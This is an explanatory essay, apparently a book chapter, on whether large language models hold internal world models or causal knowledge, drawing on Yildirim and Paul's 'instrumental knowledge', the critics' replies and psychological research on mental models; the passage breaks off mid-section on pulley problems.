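# Do Large Language Models Have Causal Knowledge of the World? Inferring Internal Models from Behaviour

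## What does it mean to say that a language model has a model of the world?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Models such as OpenAI's GPT series answer questions about objects, places, illnesses and people, although they learn mostly from text. Researchers disagree about how they do this. Some think a network that predicts text well enough comes to contain a model of the world the text describes, while others think it contains a very large stock of patterns in wording. Researchers also disagree about whether such a model of the world would amount to causal knowledge, which means knowing what would happen if someone changed something, beyond knowing which things tend to occur together.

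A small experiment shows how a language model can give right answers without an inner model of what it is asked about. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. GPT-4 correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten runs. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", GPT-4 wrongly answered in eight out of ten runs that the cube on the sphere is easier.

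The two questions differ in wording but not in physics, since a cube on a curved top tends to tip off whatever the shapes are called. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the competing phrases are, given how their words occur together in text, which would work well for common phrases and worse for rare ones. With only ten runs, the sphere-and-cube answers may have been guesswork rather than a steady error, since a fair coin gives eight or more heads in ten tosses about one time in eighteen. But the drop from ten right answers to at most two is too large to be explained by chance.

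The result describes one model from 2023 and is already dated, because examples of this sort age fast. In his talk *Language Models as World Models*, the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas (2024) began with a story that GPT-3 got wrong in 2020. Penny warns Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one, and in GPT-3's continuation Janet says she will get Jack a top. Andreas remarked that newer models had stopped making that mistake by 2024, but that similar ones were easy to find.

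The distinction behind the example has held up better than the example itself. Predictive competence means reliably giving correct outputs over some range of inputs, whatever the inner process. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses to stand for that thing. If Yildirim and Paul had tested only the ball and the box, GPT-4 would have scored perfectly, but they would not have learned whether it represented round things as likely to roll. Its wrong answers about the sphere and the cube don't prove that it lacked a relevant representation, either. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that a child may fail a psychological test because she misunderstands the wording. Similarly, GPT-4 might have had a usable representation of balancing that the words "ball" and "box"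 activated but "sphere" and "cube" did not.

The rival explanation for good scores is that the model uses heuristics, shortcuts that often give the right answer without tracking what makes it right. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Melanie Mitchell, 2025) describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Malignant lesions in its training set more often had a ruler next to them, and the network did well on similar photographs partly because it had learned to use the ruler as a sign of malignancy.

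### How a language model works

Before training starts, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's software cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network is a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters: between ten billion and a trillion of them, by the estimate that Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give for models of that period. At first the parameters are random. The network receives the beginning of a passage, say "The cat is on the", and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program looks up the token that actually came next and shifts the parameters slightly, in the direction that would have made this token more probable. The usual penalty is

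−ln p(next token | tokens so far),

so that if the network gave "mat" a probability of 0.1 the penalty is about 2.3, and if it gave 0.5 the penalty is about 0.7. After billions of such steps the network writes fluently.

Fluent text may still be false or useless, so developers train the network further. In one common method, people rank different responses to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and developers use its scores to adjust the first network.

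The next-token penalty determines what training rewards, but not which calculation the network learns to use, so finding that out takes evidence about the trained network. Some critics conclude that a network which minimises this penalty cannot contain a model of anything, because the penalty is not defined in terms of objects or truth. Millière and Buckner call this step the Redescription Fallacy. It is like arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings.

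The trained model's parameters stay fixed during use. The network turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and further arithmetic transforms the result. The network then uses the last token's vector in the top layer to compute probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

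The network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, so they change with each prompt, while its parameters stay the same. General information, such as the fact that balls roll, has to be stored in the parameters. If GPT-4 represented this particular ball on this particular box, it did so with a pattern of activations.

### A map that preserves structure

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, acknowledges that the field has no consensus on what a world model is. A workable definition is that a world model is an internal structure whose parts and relations mirror those of some part of the world, and which the system uses to produce its outputs. Yildirim and Paul call this mirroring homomorphic, the mathematical term for structure-preserving. The idea is related to the "mental model" in psychology, a small-scale inner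 model that a person can run to predict, explain or plan.

A railway line shows what this amounts to. Four stations, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dale, lie on it from west to east. Somebody draws four dots in a row and assigns one to each station; call this assignment φ. The drawing preserves the order of the line if, for any two stations x and y,

x lies west of y exactly when φ(x) lies to the left of φ(y).

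A homomorphism strictly needs only the step from world to paper, but reading answers off the paper needs the reverse step too. A traveller can now see that the train from Ash to Dale stops at Birch and then Cedar, and that the train from Dale to Birch stops at Cedar. The four dots give the order of stops for all twelve possible journeys between different stations. The drawing leaves out distances, curves and gradients, which the traveller doesn't need to work out the order of stops. If the draughtsman swaps the dots for Birch and Cedar, each station still has its own dot, but the order is wrong and so are the directions.

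A clerk with no diagram could answer the same twelve questions equally well from a list of the journeys, so nobody could tell from the answers alone which one the clerk was using. But if the railway opens a new station between Birch and Cedar, the diagram needs only one more dot, while the list needs eight new entries and corrections to eight old ones. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make the same point with noughts and crosses. A program could predict every board position perfectly from a stored table of move sequences, but saying that it had a model of the game would be unhelpful.

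The system must also use the structure. If the clerk keeps a correct diagram in a locked drawer and answers from the list, the diagram does not explain the answers. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that does use such a structure. Its control network reduces a camera image of the living room to the robot's position on a simplified floor plan, and that position is enough to determine what the motors do. They then develop formal criteria for when a network contains such a structure.

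In a language model, the dots would be patterns of activations, and the positions would have to come from the text. Andreas describes how this would work for a story, with each sentence updating a record of who is where and who has what. "She gave it to him" moves the top from Janet to Jack, so Janet no longer has it, though the text never states this. If a network's activations encoded such a record, and its next words depended on that record, the network would have a world model of the story. This is a modest kind of world model, and people who argue about world models often mean something larger.

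### Maps, orreries and simulators

Andreas sorts models by the questions they let a user answer, using the solar system as his example. A printed map shows the sizes of the planets and their distances from the sun. A user can work out from it how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury, even if nobody has written down that difference. But the map can't be used to predict where Saturn will be in three weeks. Questions about motion require something like an orrery, a mechanical model with a crank that moves the planets at the correct relative speeds. To find out when the next eclipse is due, the user turns the crank until the sun, the earth and the moon line up, and reads off the date.

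But the maker fixed the orrery's orbits in the metal, so to show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, the user would have to calculate the new orbits by some other means and rebuild it. A simulator is a program that uses the law of gravity to compute the bodies' motions from their masses, positions and velocities, so the user can answer the same question by changing the starting point. However, a simulator needs more computation, and each question takes more work to set up.

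The comparison separates claims of different strength about language models. The map corresponds to the claim that a network tracks the present state of something, and the orrery to the claim that it can predict how that state changes. The simulator, the only causal model of the three, corresponds to the claim that the network can work out what would happen under an intervention, which is an action that sets a variable in the world from outside.

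An orrery predicts the planets' positions well, but it does not represent what causes their motion. If Jupiter is removed from it, the other planets move exactly as before because gears drive them, whereas the real orbits would slowly change without Jupiter's pull. Similarly, suppose that a lamp at Dale lights up two minutes before each train arrives. A model of the line's normal operation can use the lamp to forecast every train correctly. Now suppose that a technician lights the lamp by hand. A model that represents only the correlation between lamp and train will forecast a train, but one that represents the approaching train as the cause of the lamp lighting up will not.

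The categories are less distinct than their names suggest, and Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, "world model" commonly means a component that predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action. Such a component can be used to answer questions about the actions it covers but may be useless for questions about others. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that a model's predictions can be coherent without depending on the action, and reserves the term "simulator" for models in which changing an action or premise produces a stable change in the right direction.

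Researchers use the term "world model" for different points on this scale. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition, which they class as the map type. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* sets a stricter requirement, that a useful world model must predict how the environment changes under intervention as well as how observations vary together. Yildirim and Paul are also near the simulator end, since their examples include physics engines, the programs that compute how objects move in computer graphics. Showing that a network meets Li and colleagues' definition therefore may not settle whether it has a world model in Yildirim and Paul's sense. In the balancing case, a map-type state would record that the cube is on top of the sphere, and an orrery-type model would also predict that the cube falls off. A simulator could also predict what would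 happen if the two were glued together.

In 2024, Andreas placed language models between maps and orreries when they generate text in the ordinary way. He thought they might be starting to move further up the scale when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps. In early 2025, Mitchell knew of little evidence that language models do anything like detailed causal simulation. The 2026 textbook by van Duijn and colleagues uses a cruder division. A model has a world model in the weak sense if researchers can read the state of the world from its activations, and in the strong sense if that representation is also coherent, causally affects the model's outputs and carries over to new situations. They find that the evidence mostly supports the weak sense, and that models reach the strong sense in narrow domains that the training data cover densely. Studying a network's internals requires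 access to its parameters, so much of the evidence from such studies comes from small models and is a poor guide to what the largest current systems contain.

### Where the disagreement lies

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that learns to predict text accurately learns a compressed and usable representation of the world. Sceptics hold that the networks learn surface patterns. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, whom Mitchell cites alongside Sutskever, attributes their success to "approximate retrieval" from a vast store of training text. Researchers in language processing split almost evenly in a 2022 survey on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

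Some sceptics point to what language models lack by design. Gary Marcus (2025), in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, observes that a video game keeps an explicit record of its characters, their locations and their belongings, and that language models are designed to work without one. He is right about the design, but training might still produce something that does the same job. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist who builds computational models of human thought, counts world modelling and causal reasoning among the abilities outside language, and concludes that language alone is not enough to build a thinking machine. Yildirim and Paul take a middle position. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which a system has because it can perform tasks, but say that crediting them with causal models of the world takes, for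 now, "a leap of faith".

Researchers have recovered rough geographical maps from the activations of language models, which started an argument over whether a map is a model at all. Andreas notes that map-like structure also appears in much simpler systems built on word statistics. Someone who thinks that language models learn only patterns in text can accept the maps without changing their view, since the patterns in which place names occur together already contain a good deal of geography. Evidence of sensitivity to interventions would be harder to reconcile with that view.

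There is no agreed test for whether a language model has a model of the world. Millière and Buckner say this is because the notion is often vague and because it is hard to design an experiment that distinguishes a network relying on shallow heuristics from one that represents how its subject matter works. They discuss a study in which GPT-4 received one example of a text-based computer game and had to write a new one about a different everyday task, such as building a campfire. GPT-4's games ran in 28% of cases, and in 57% when it could see the error messages and correct its mistakes. Millière and Buckner call this very tentative evidence that GPT-4 represented how the objects in the game interact. Stronger evidence would require examining the model's activations, which outside researchers could not do because OpenAI had not released its parameters.

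## What is the "leap of faith", and must it be taken?

In a 2024 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, the psychologist Yildirim and the philosopher Paul, both at Yale, ask in what sense a system like GPT-4 knows anything. Outsiders could not examine GPT-4's activations, so Yildirim and Paul started from what it could do. They answer that it has instrumental knowledge, but that whether it also has the ordinary human kind, which they call worldly knowledge, depends on what training has built inside it.

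### From doing tasks to knowing things

Instrumental knowledge is knowledge of true propositions that a system has in virtue of its abilities. GPT-4 demonstrates it about balls and boxes if it answers correctly when asked in ordinary words and can also do a wide range of other tasks. A talking doll whose only recording is a true sentence about balls and boxes wouldn't have instrumental knowledge of that truth, because the doll can do nothing else.

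Yildirim and Paul trace these abilities to the tasks that occur in ordinary text. When "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") follows a long post, a summary usually comes next. When an English sentence appears next to a French one, the French is often a translation. A network could predict such text better by inferring which task is under way and using that to predict the next words. OpenAI researchers speculated in 2019 that accurate prediction might require this kind of inference, and Yildirim and Paul treat it as a possible source of instrumental knowledge.

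Yildirim and Paul therefore mean more by "instrumental knowledge" than a command of grammar and word patterns. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing software in human terms, explains the term as statistical connections that allow useful predictions, which understates it. Yildirim and Paul point out that a network can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. They also argue that the training that follows next-token prediction can't account for all of a model's abilities, because it adapts only certain output stages. The second argument is weak, because developers can, and often do, adjust every parameter in that training, but the first doesn't depend on it.

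Worldly knowledge requires more, in that a person must use a world model to grasp what a statement is about. To know that a ball on a box is easier to balance than a box on a ball, for example, she draws on a model of how objects move and respond to forces. Yildirim and Paul identify this with the knowledge that philosophers have traditionally analysed, which requires a true belief held on good grounds.

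Translation software is their example of a system that might have instrumental knowledge with little or no worldly knowledge. A program might translate a French soufflé recipe into good English without representing eggs. Most progress in machine translation came from better statistics about how words and phrases in one language match those in another, and little came from programs that analyse meaning.

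To translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" into French, a translator has to choose a masculine or a feminine pronoun, and so decide whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big. English grammar doesn't settle that, but knowing how things fit into containers does. The example shows that a world model can help with a task that consists entirely of words, though it doesn't prove that good translation needs one, because a program could also choose the pronoun from statistics about which nouns go with "too big".

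### Prediction as compression

Yildirim and Paul's next step is to treat prediction as a form of compression. With logarithms to base 2, the training penalty for a token is the number of bits that an ideal code based on the network's probabilities would use for it:

bits for a token = −log₂ p(token | tokens so far).

A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth takes three. Added up over a whole text, the penalties give almost exactly the size of the file you would get by compressing the text with the network's predictions. A network that learns to predict text better can therefore compress it further. Yildirim and Paul cite the writer Ted Chiang, who observed that the network has too few parameters to memorise its training text, so it has to exploit regularities in it.

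A short description of data is often a description of what produced them. Suppose the training text included thousands of travellers' accounts of the railway line from Ash to Dale. A network could store every sequence of stops, like the clerk with the list, or only the order of the four stations, as in the diagram. Yildirim and Paul likewise describe world models as a small set of variables and the dependencies between them, from which much else follows. They speculate that compression could lead a network to recover the process that generated its data.

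Yildirim and Paul concede that whether language models do recover causal abstractions of the world, or even could, "involves a leap of faith", for two reasons. First, any set of data can be compressed in many ways. A zip program shrinks a novel by replacing repeated strings of letters with references to earlier ones, without representing any of the plot. Second, several processes generate text at once: the rules of the language, the ways people set and answer tasks, and the events people saw or took part in before writing about them. A network might recover a lot about grammar and tasks but very little about the events. They think the possibility is still worth examining because people who credit language models with general intelligence often rely on it.

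The railway example shows a further difficulty that they give less attention. The order of the stations is a map in Andreas's sense. A network that recovered it could work out every journey in the text but could not tell what would happen if a flood closed the track at Birch. Compression favours whatever shortens the description of the training text, and for many texts a map, or a record of what usually follows what, may be enough to do that.

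### Why they think the leap is realistic

Yildirim and Paul's main evidence comes from small networks in narrow domains. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its activations encoded the state of the board, and that its next moves depended on this encoding. Yildirim and Paul also cite a network trained on programs in a toy programming language, and one that Meta trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Researchers could determine from the protein network's activations which parts of the folded molecule touch each other.

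These results refute the general claim that a network trained on sequences can represent only sequences, and Yildirim and Paul conclude from the Othello study that the leap is "a realistic outcome". They add three caveats. First, the domains were small and the training data covered them densely, with more than a million examples for a board of 64 squares. Nobody knows whether even the largest collections of text cover the wider world well enough. Second, the basic parts of each domain, such as the squares of a board, could be listed and given their own tokens, whereas no English word stands for exactly how slippery a particular floor is. Third, a world model might take a lot of computation to run.

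The evidence from networks trained on ordinary language was weaker. In one study of colour words, the similarities between colours in the network had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those in human perception. Yildirim and Paul considered this significant because colour is a simple domain that people often write about. They expected larger and better trained models to perform better, but thought that in most realistic settings a model would acquire mainly instrumental knowledge, along with partial worldly knowledge.

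### Only as much of the world as training rewards

Yildirim and Paul then propose an account of how much worldly knowledge a language model will acquire. They borrow it from research on bounded rationality, which treats thinking as the best use of limited resources. People don't simulate the world in full. A rough idea of the slope is enough to tell whether spilt water will run left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a much more detailed simulation. They also describe a 2022 theory that people planning a route through a maze represent only some of the walls, because representing the others isn't worth the effort.

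Yildirim and Paul put the proposal in words, but a formula makes the trade-off clearer. Of the inner models M that a network could learn, training would favour the one with the highest value of

V(M) − λC(M),

where V(M) is how much M improves performance on the tasks that come up in training, C(M) is what M costs, and λ is how scarce the resources are. A feature of the world gets into M only if it pays for itself. If few training texts depend on whether a cube will stay on a sphere, a model of balancing earns little, and a comparison of familiar phrases may do nearly as well.

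For a person, the constraint is largely effort at the time of thinking. An ordinary language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token, however hard the question is, so its constraint must be mostly storage space. Parameters that store how objects balance can't also store French spelling or football results. Yildirim and Paul note that this trade-off happens implicitly, inside a system that is hard to inspect or control.

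If the proposal is right, models should do well where a coarse simulation is enough and get worse as questions require finer detail. Someone who thinks the models have only heuristics would predict much the same, since shortcuts also fail on detailed and unusual questions. Without an independent measure of what training rewarded, a defender of the proposal can attribute any failure to detail that wasn't worth learning. A more useful prediction of the proposal is that the amount of world structure in a model should change with its training tasks. Results from a 2023 model that mostly learned to continue text may be a poor guide to what a newer model contains if developers rewarded it for repairing software or running simulated experiments.

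### The map, the abacus and the traffic light

Goddu, Noë and Thompson replied to Yildirim and Paul's article with a two-page letter in the same journal, *LLMs don’t know anything* (2024). They agree that language models are impressive, but object that the article treats them as agents when they are only models, and that it allows causal understanding to come from mere prediction. "The map does not know the way home," they write, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. The knowledge belongs to the people who make and use these tools. The tools have no aims of their own, and a language model has more in common with them than with their users.

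They also object to the term "instrumental knowledge". In research on animal learning, it means knowledge of the effects of one's own actions, such as what a rat has when it has learned that pressing a lever brings food. Yildirim and Paul apply the term to a system that learned by predicting text, which their critics say is nearly the opposite. The label will mislead psychologists, so the complaint is fair, but it doesn't affect the definition, since Yildirim and Paul say what they mean by the term and could have picked another.

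To separate prediction from causal understanding, the letter describes coloured light on a wall, cycling through green, yellow and red. Someone who watches for a while can predict that green will follow red without knowing that a traffic light outside the window produces the colours, or that they would stop without it. Goddu and colleagues argue that no amount of prediction from observations can supply the notion of making something happen. They cite evidence from developmental psychology that children get this notion from their own and other people's goal-directed actions.

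Where Yildirim and Paul admitted to one leap of faith, Goddu and colleagues count three, and they call all of them absurd. One is to suppose that a model of something could become the thing it models. Another is that detecting statistical patterns and generating tokens could yield causal knowledge. The last is to treat language models as agents. Each charge rests on its own premise:

- A device that people build to imitate a knower, for their own purposes, remains an imitation.
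- Causal knowledge cannot come from prediction alone, however accurate the prediction is.
- Only an agent can know anything, and language models are not agents.

Only the premise about prediction concerns the leap that Yildirim and Paul had in mind. Whether that premise holds for text is a question about learning. The watcher at the wall is an imperfect comparison because she sees only colours, whereas a language model's training text includes people's explanations of how traffic lights work. The premises about imitation and agency are about what knowledge is, and they would apply even to a language model that contained a perfect causal model of the world.

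### Can a model be what it models?

Goddu and colleagues call ChatGPT "a pretend subject", designed by real subjects to seem like one. Models often lack the properties of what they model, but not always. A simulated storm doesn't make anybody wet, but a model aeroplane can fly. The critics therefore need a reason to think that knowledge is one of the properties a model lacks.

The map and the abacus don't supply one, because they leave out what Yildirim and Paul are suggesting. A person has to read a map or move the beads of an abacus. Yildirim and Paul hypothesize that the map is inside the network, and that the network uses it to get from the question to the answer. Goddu and colleagues compare the language model to the railway clerk's diagram, but on this hypothesis it is more like the clerk who consults the diagram. The critics could point out that a person still has to ask the question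 and use the answer, but the clerk's customers do both of these things too.

Goddu and colleagues' other reason is that language models only perform our tasks, so their answers count as true and relevant only by our standards. But a sniffer dog at an airport also performs somebody else's task, and it knows which suitcase smells of heroin even though it has no interest in keeping heroin out of the country. The critics can reply that the dog wants its reward and is a living animal with needs of its own. Perhaps this is the difference that matters, but then the argument depends on the claim that a knower must be an agent, and no longer on the language model being a model or a tool. The charge that a model can't become what it models adds little to that claim.

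### Does a system have to act in order to know?

The charge about agency is the most sweeping of the three. Goddu and colleagues write that language models "do not really do anything at all" and are therefore in no position to know anything.

In 2024 most people used language models in a chat window, where the description was somewhat plausible. By 2026 developers were routinely running them as agents, in the software industry's sense. A program gives the model a goal, carries out the commands in its output, adds the results to its prompt and lets it continue, sometimes for many hours. Suppose such a model changes a line of code and runs the tests, which fail. It then restores the line and runs them again, and they pass. The model's own output caused the change in the test results. Developers also train models by trial and reward on tasks like this one, so the results of a model's actions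 shape its parameters.

This weakens part of the critics' case, the claim that such systems can learn only from a record of what followed what. The critics reserved the term "instrumental knowledge" for what people and animals learn from the connection between their actions and the outcomes, and models that work in this way receive information about exactly that connection. It doesn't follow that they grasp it. A network might have learned only that the command to restore a line often comes after a report of failed tests, which would be a heuristic like any other.

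The use of models as agents doesn't answer another part of Goddu and colleagues' argument, that people learn by making the differences they need and want to make, as social and biological organisms. A program that books flights has no need to travel. It gets its goal from the user or the developer, and more tools or time wouldn't give it needs. If being an agent requires having needs of one's own, the systems of 2026 are no more agents than those of 2024 were.

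Then it matters whether a knower must have needs. One reason to think so is that getting things right or wrong may require having something at stake. If a map shows a bridge that has fallen down, a traveller who relies on it is mistaken and suffers for it, but nothing is at stake for the map. A possible objection is that people know countless facts that serve none of their purposes, such as the names of characters in films they disliked. But people have purposes in the rest of their lives, so these cases don't show that a thing with no purposes at all could know something. The letter doesn't settle the matter, because it mostly asserts that language models are not agents and refers to other work for the argument.

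Experts don't generally regard the question as closed. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) reports a survey in which 54% of philosophers said that language models do not know anything at present and 11% said that they do. Asked whether language models could know things in theory, 33% of the philosophers said no and 24% said yes. Computer scientists were more likely to say yes, with 34% doing so about current models and 55% about what is possible in theory. Anyone who accepts that tools cannot know things and that language models can only ever be tools must rule out knowledge even in theory, but many of the philosophers who denied that current models know anything did not rule it out.

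### Paul's later account

Yildirim and Paul published a *Response to Goddu et al.* in 2024. In January 2026, Paul set out a taxonomy of knowledge that retains instrumental knowledge. This kind of knowledge, which a thermostat lacks, requires reliability and a true instrumental belief.

The thermostat is a useful test because it is highly reliable and its reading is usually correct. Truth and reliability therefore can't be sufficient for knowledge, and the belief condition must help rule the thermostat out. Under the earlier article's definition, a thermostat would fail simply because it does only one thing. Paul also can't say that a system has a belief whenever it is useful to describe it as having one, because she objects to interpretationism, the view that beliefs are whatever best explains a system's behaviour.

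Reliability also has to be measured over some range of cases. In the balancing test, GPT-4 answered one wording of the question reliably but was unreliable about the underlying fact. Anyone who wants to credit it with instrumental knowledge that round things make poor supports has to say which wordings count. The more wordings they include, the harder it is to answer them all reliably without something like a model of balancing.

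Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, judge language models less favourably than Paul does. They apply the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief and conclude that the models lack belief and justification, and do not evaluate whether their output is true. They differ from Paul partly because they use a different standard. A system can be reliable without being able to give or weigh reasons, so a model could meet Paul's reliability condition and still fail the traditional requirement of justification.

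Paul does not take the leap. She says that language models do not seem to have world models, but in her view they could still have instrumental knowledge, which does not require one. Someone can therefore say, without a leap of faith, that a language model knows the boiling point of water in the instrumental sense. But they need either the leap or some evidence about the inside of the model to say that it knows, in the worldly sense, what would happen to the water if someone turned off the stove.

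This puts Paul closer to her critics than the papers' titles suggest. Both sides think that human knowledge of the world includes a grasp of causes, and that fluent, correct answers don't prove that a language model has that grasp. They disagree about whether reliable success at tasks counts as knowledge of any kind, and whether a system that learns by prediction could ever grasp causes.

Suppose researchers looked inside a language model trained only to predict text and found a working simulator of balance. The simulator has variables for weight, slope and contact, the model uses it to answer questions, and it gives the right result when someone glues the cube to the sphere. The model would then meet Yildirim and Paul's condition for worldly knowledge, at least for balancing, and no leap of faith would be needed. Goddu and colleagues would have to explain how learning to predict text had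 produced the simulator. But they could still say that it is a tool like an abacus, which belongs to the people who use it, because their objection about agency does not depend on what is inside the model.

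## What is a mental model in psychology, and does the idea fit a language model?

The idea of an inner model, which Yildirim and Paul require for worldly knowledge, comes from psychology and goes back at least to the 1940s. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that people predict events by imitating them inside their heads. He compared this to how an engineer can work out whether a bridge will bear a train before building it. She represents the bridge in numbers, derives other numbers from them, and uses the result to build the bridge. Some machines, Craik noted, go through the same three steps. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, combines oscillations of different frequencies into one that follows the height of the water. It looks nothing like a tide, but it has what Craik called a similar "relation-structure", meaning that it works in the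 same way as the tide in the respects under consideration.

Craik suggested that patterns of nervous activity serve the same function as the pulleys. An animal with a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and its own possible actions could use it to test several actions and choose the best before moving. He admitted that there was little physiological evidence for this. He also expected any such model to break down at some point, because it differs from what it imitates.

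The tide predictor is close to what Andreas calls an orrery, because it would keep predicting the old tides if engineers dredged the harbour. The bridge designer needs something closer to a simulator to work out what a thicker girder would do. Craik's term "small-scale model" covers both, so a language model could have one without any causal knowledge.

### Two traditions

Johnson-Laird (1980), in *Mental Models in Cognitive Science*, illustrated Craik's idea with a robot that roams a table top and rings a bell when it reaches the edge. The robot's main wheels drive two small wheels that move a piece of sandpaper across its baseplate, so their position on the paper corresponds to the robot's position on the table. The paper is thicker along its border, and when a small wheel runs into the border, a circuit closes and the bell rings, even though the robot has no sensor for edges. The sandpaper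 mirrors the table and the robot uses it, so it is a world model, though a very limited one. If somebody picked the robot up and put it down elsewhere on the table, the small wheels' position on the paper would no longer match the robot's position on the table.

Johnson-Laird wanted to explain how people reason from sentences. Told that some of the parents in a room are drivers and that all of the drivers are scientists, most people who draw a conclusion say that some of the parents are scientists. It follows equally well that some of the scientists are parents. In one study, about half of the responses to premises arranged in this way ran from parents to scientists, and about one in twenty ran the other way. To explain the preference, Johnson-Laird proposed that people imagine a few individuals, mark some of the parents as drivers and the drivers as scientists, and read off the conclusion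 in the order in which they built the picture. His *Mental models* (1983) extended this into a general theory of how people understand language and the world.

These models are temporary sketches, set up for one problem. Gentner's encyclopedia article *Mental Models, Psychology of* (2002) contrasts them with people's lasting knowledge of particular domains, which a second group of researchers studies. That group's founding collection, edited by Gentner and Albert Stevens, came out in the same year as Johnson-Laird's book and has the same title, *Mental Models*. One chapter is about how people understand electricity. Some think of current as water flowing through a pipe, and others as a crowd moving through a corridor. The water picture makes it easy to see what a second battery does, since it acts as another pump, while the crowd picture makes resistors easier to understand, as gates. People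 with the water picture predicted the effect of combining batteries more accurately, and those with the crowd picture did better on resistors. This is good evidence that they reasoned with the pictures, because we can predict where people will make mistakes from the picture they hold.

Many of these models are false. Gentner describes householders who believe a thermostat works like a tap, so that turning it up high heats the house faster. Most thermostats only set the temperature at which the furnace switches off. In records of thermostat settings from real homes, some families constantly adjusted the dial, as someone with the tap model would, and wasted considerable fuel. People can also hold several inconsistent models. A beginner may give one explanation for why a towel dries in the sun and a quite different one for why a puddle disappears.

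In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the opening chapter of the collection, Norman describes watching experienced users of pocket calculators press the clear button several times, sometimes on machines that needed no clearing, because "you never know". He concludes that people's mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people confuse similar devices, and that their ability to run their models is severely limited. He also warns researchers to distinguish a person's mental model from the researcher's description of it. The warning applies to language models too. When a researcher writes that a network "has a model of pulleys", the tidy model described is the researcher's, and whatever is in the network may be much less tidy.

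### How people animate a pulley system

The best evidence that people run models in their heads comes from mechanical problems. Hegarty's *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (2004) reviews experiments in which people saw a drawing of a rope running over three pulleys and had to say which way one of the pulleys would turn. In a real system all three start turning together, but people took longer to answer about the middle pulley than the upper one, and longest about the lower one, which is farthest from the hand that pulls the rope. When asked about the middle pulley, they looked at it and at the parts that come before it in the chain of causes, but not at the parts that come after. Hegarty infers that people start with the pull on the rope and work out the motion piece by piece, rather than picturing the whole system moving at once.

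Other experiments show that people can simulate events that they can't describe correctly. People do very poorly when asked whether water will start to pour from a wide glass and a narrow one at the same angle. But when they close their eyes and tilt an empty glass until they imagine water starting to pour out, they are almost always right. They can't do this lying down with the glass held sideways, so the simulation seems to include gravity as well as shapes.

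People also stop simulating when they find an easier method. In one study, participants began by mentally turning each gear in a row, noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions, and then used that rule instead. Hegarty therefore calls mechanical reasoning a hybrid of simulation, rules and analogies. She distinguishes a loose sense of "mental model", which covers any knowledge and processes used to understand a system, from a strict sense, in which the model has the same structure as the system and reasoning with it imitates the physical process. The gear rule belongs to a mental model only in the loose sense.

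### What would count as evidence in a language model

In these accounts, a mental model shares structure with what it represents, and a person can run it, revise it and use it when the thing it represents isn't present. A language model could have an internal model with all of these features, but researchers can't always look for them the way psychologists do.

Any structure that a language model shares with the situation it represents would have to be in its activations. Suppose a prompt describes a rope that runs from the ceiling, under a movable pulley and up to a person's hand. Researchers could train a probe, a simple function that reads a fact about the world off the activations, to recover which parts are connected. To show that the network also uses this structure, they would need to alter the encoded connection in the activations and find that the answer about force changed to match.

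Running a mental model is harder to detect. Hegarty relied mainly on response times, but the delay before a language model's one-word answer reveals little, because harder questions don't get more calculation per token. Models that write out their reasoning do produce more text for longer chains of pulleys, but a longer chain also gives them more to describe. Better evidence would come from inside the network, if the upper pulley's motion could be read from an earlier layer than the middle pulley's, and editing the earlier state changed the later one.

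For Craik, a model lets its owner test an action without performing it. A language model in a chat window is always away from the scene, but that alone does not show it can do this. *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes how the roboticist Rodney Brooks abandoned inner models in the 1980s on the grounds that "the world is its own best model". A robot with working sensors can look again. Similarly, a language model that works as an agent can run a program to find out what it does instead of predicting the result. To find out whether it can test actions in advance, researchers would have to ask for the result before the program runs, and include changes that programmers rarely make.

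A language model can take a correction into account for the rest of a conversation, such as when the user says that the rope is tied to the wall and not to the weight. A useful test would be whether the correction carries over to everything that depends on it, such as which pulleys turn, how hard the rope pulls on the wall and whether the weight rises. Lasting revision requires further training, or software that saves the correction and adds it to later prompts. People can also fail to revise their mental models. Gentner reports that many students who have learned Newton's laws still believe that a ball whirled on a string and released will keep curving.

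### Pulley diagrams as code

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave the psychologists' pulley problems to language models. They asked for a system's mechanical advantage, which is

distance the rope is pulled ÷ distance the weight rises.

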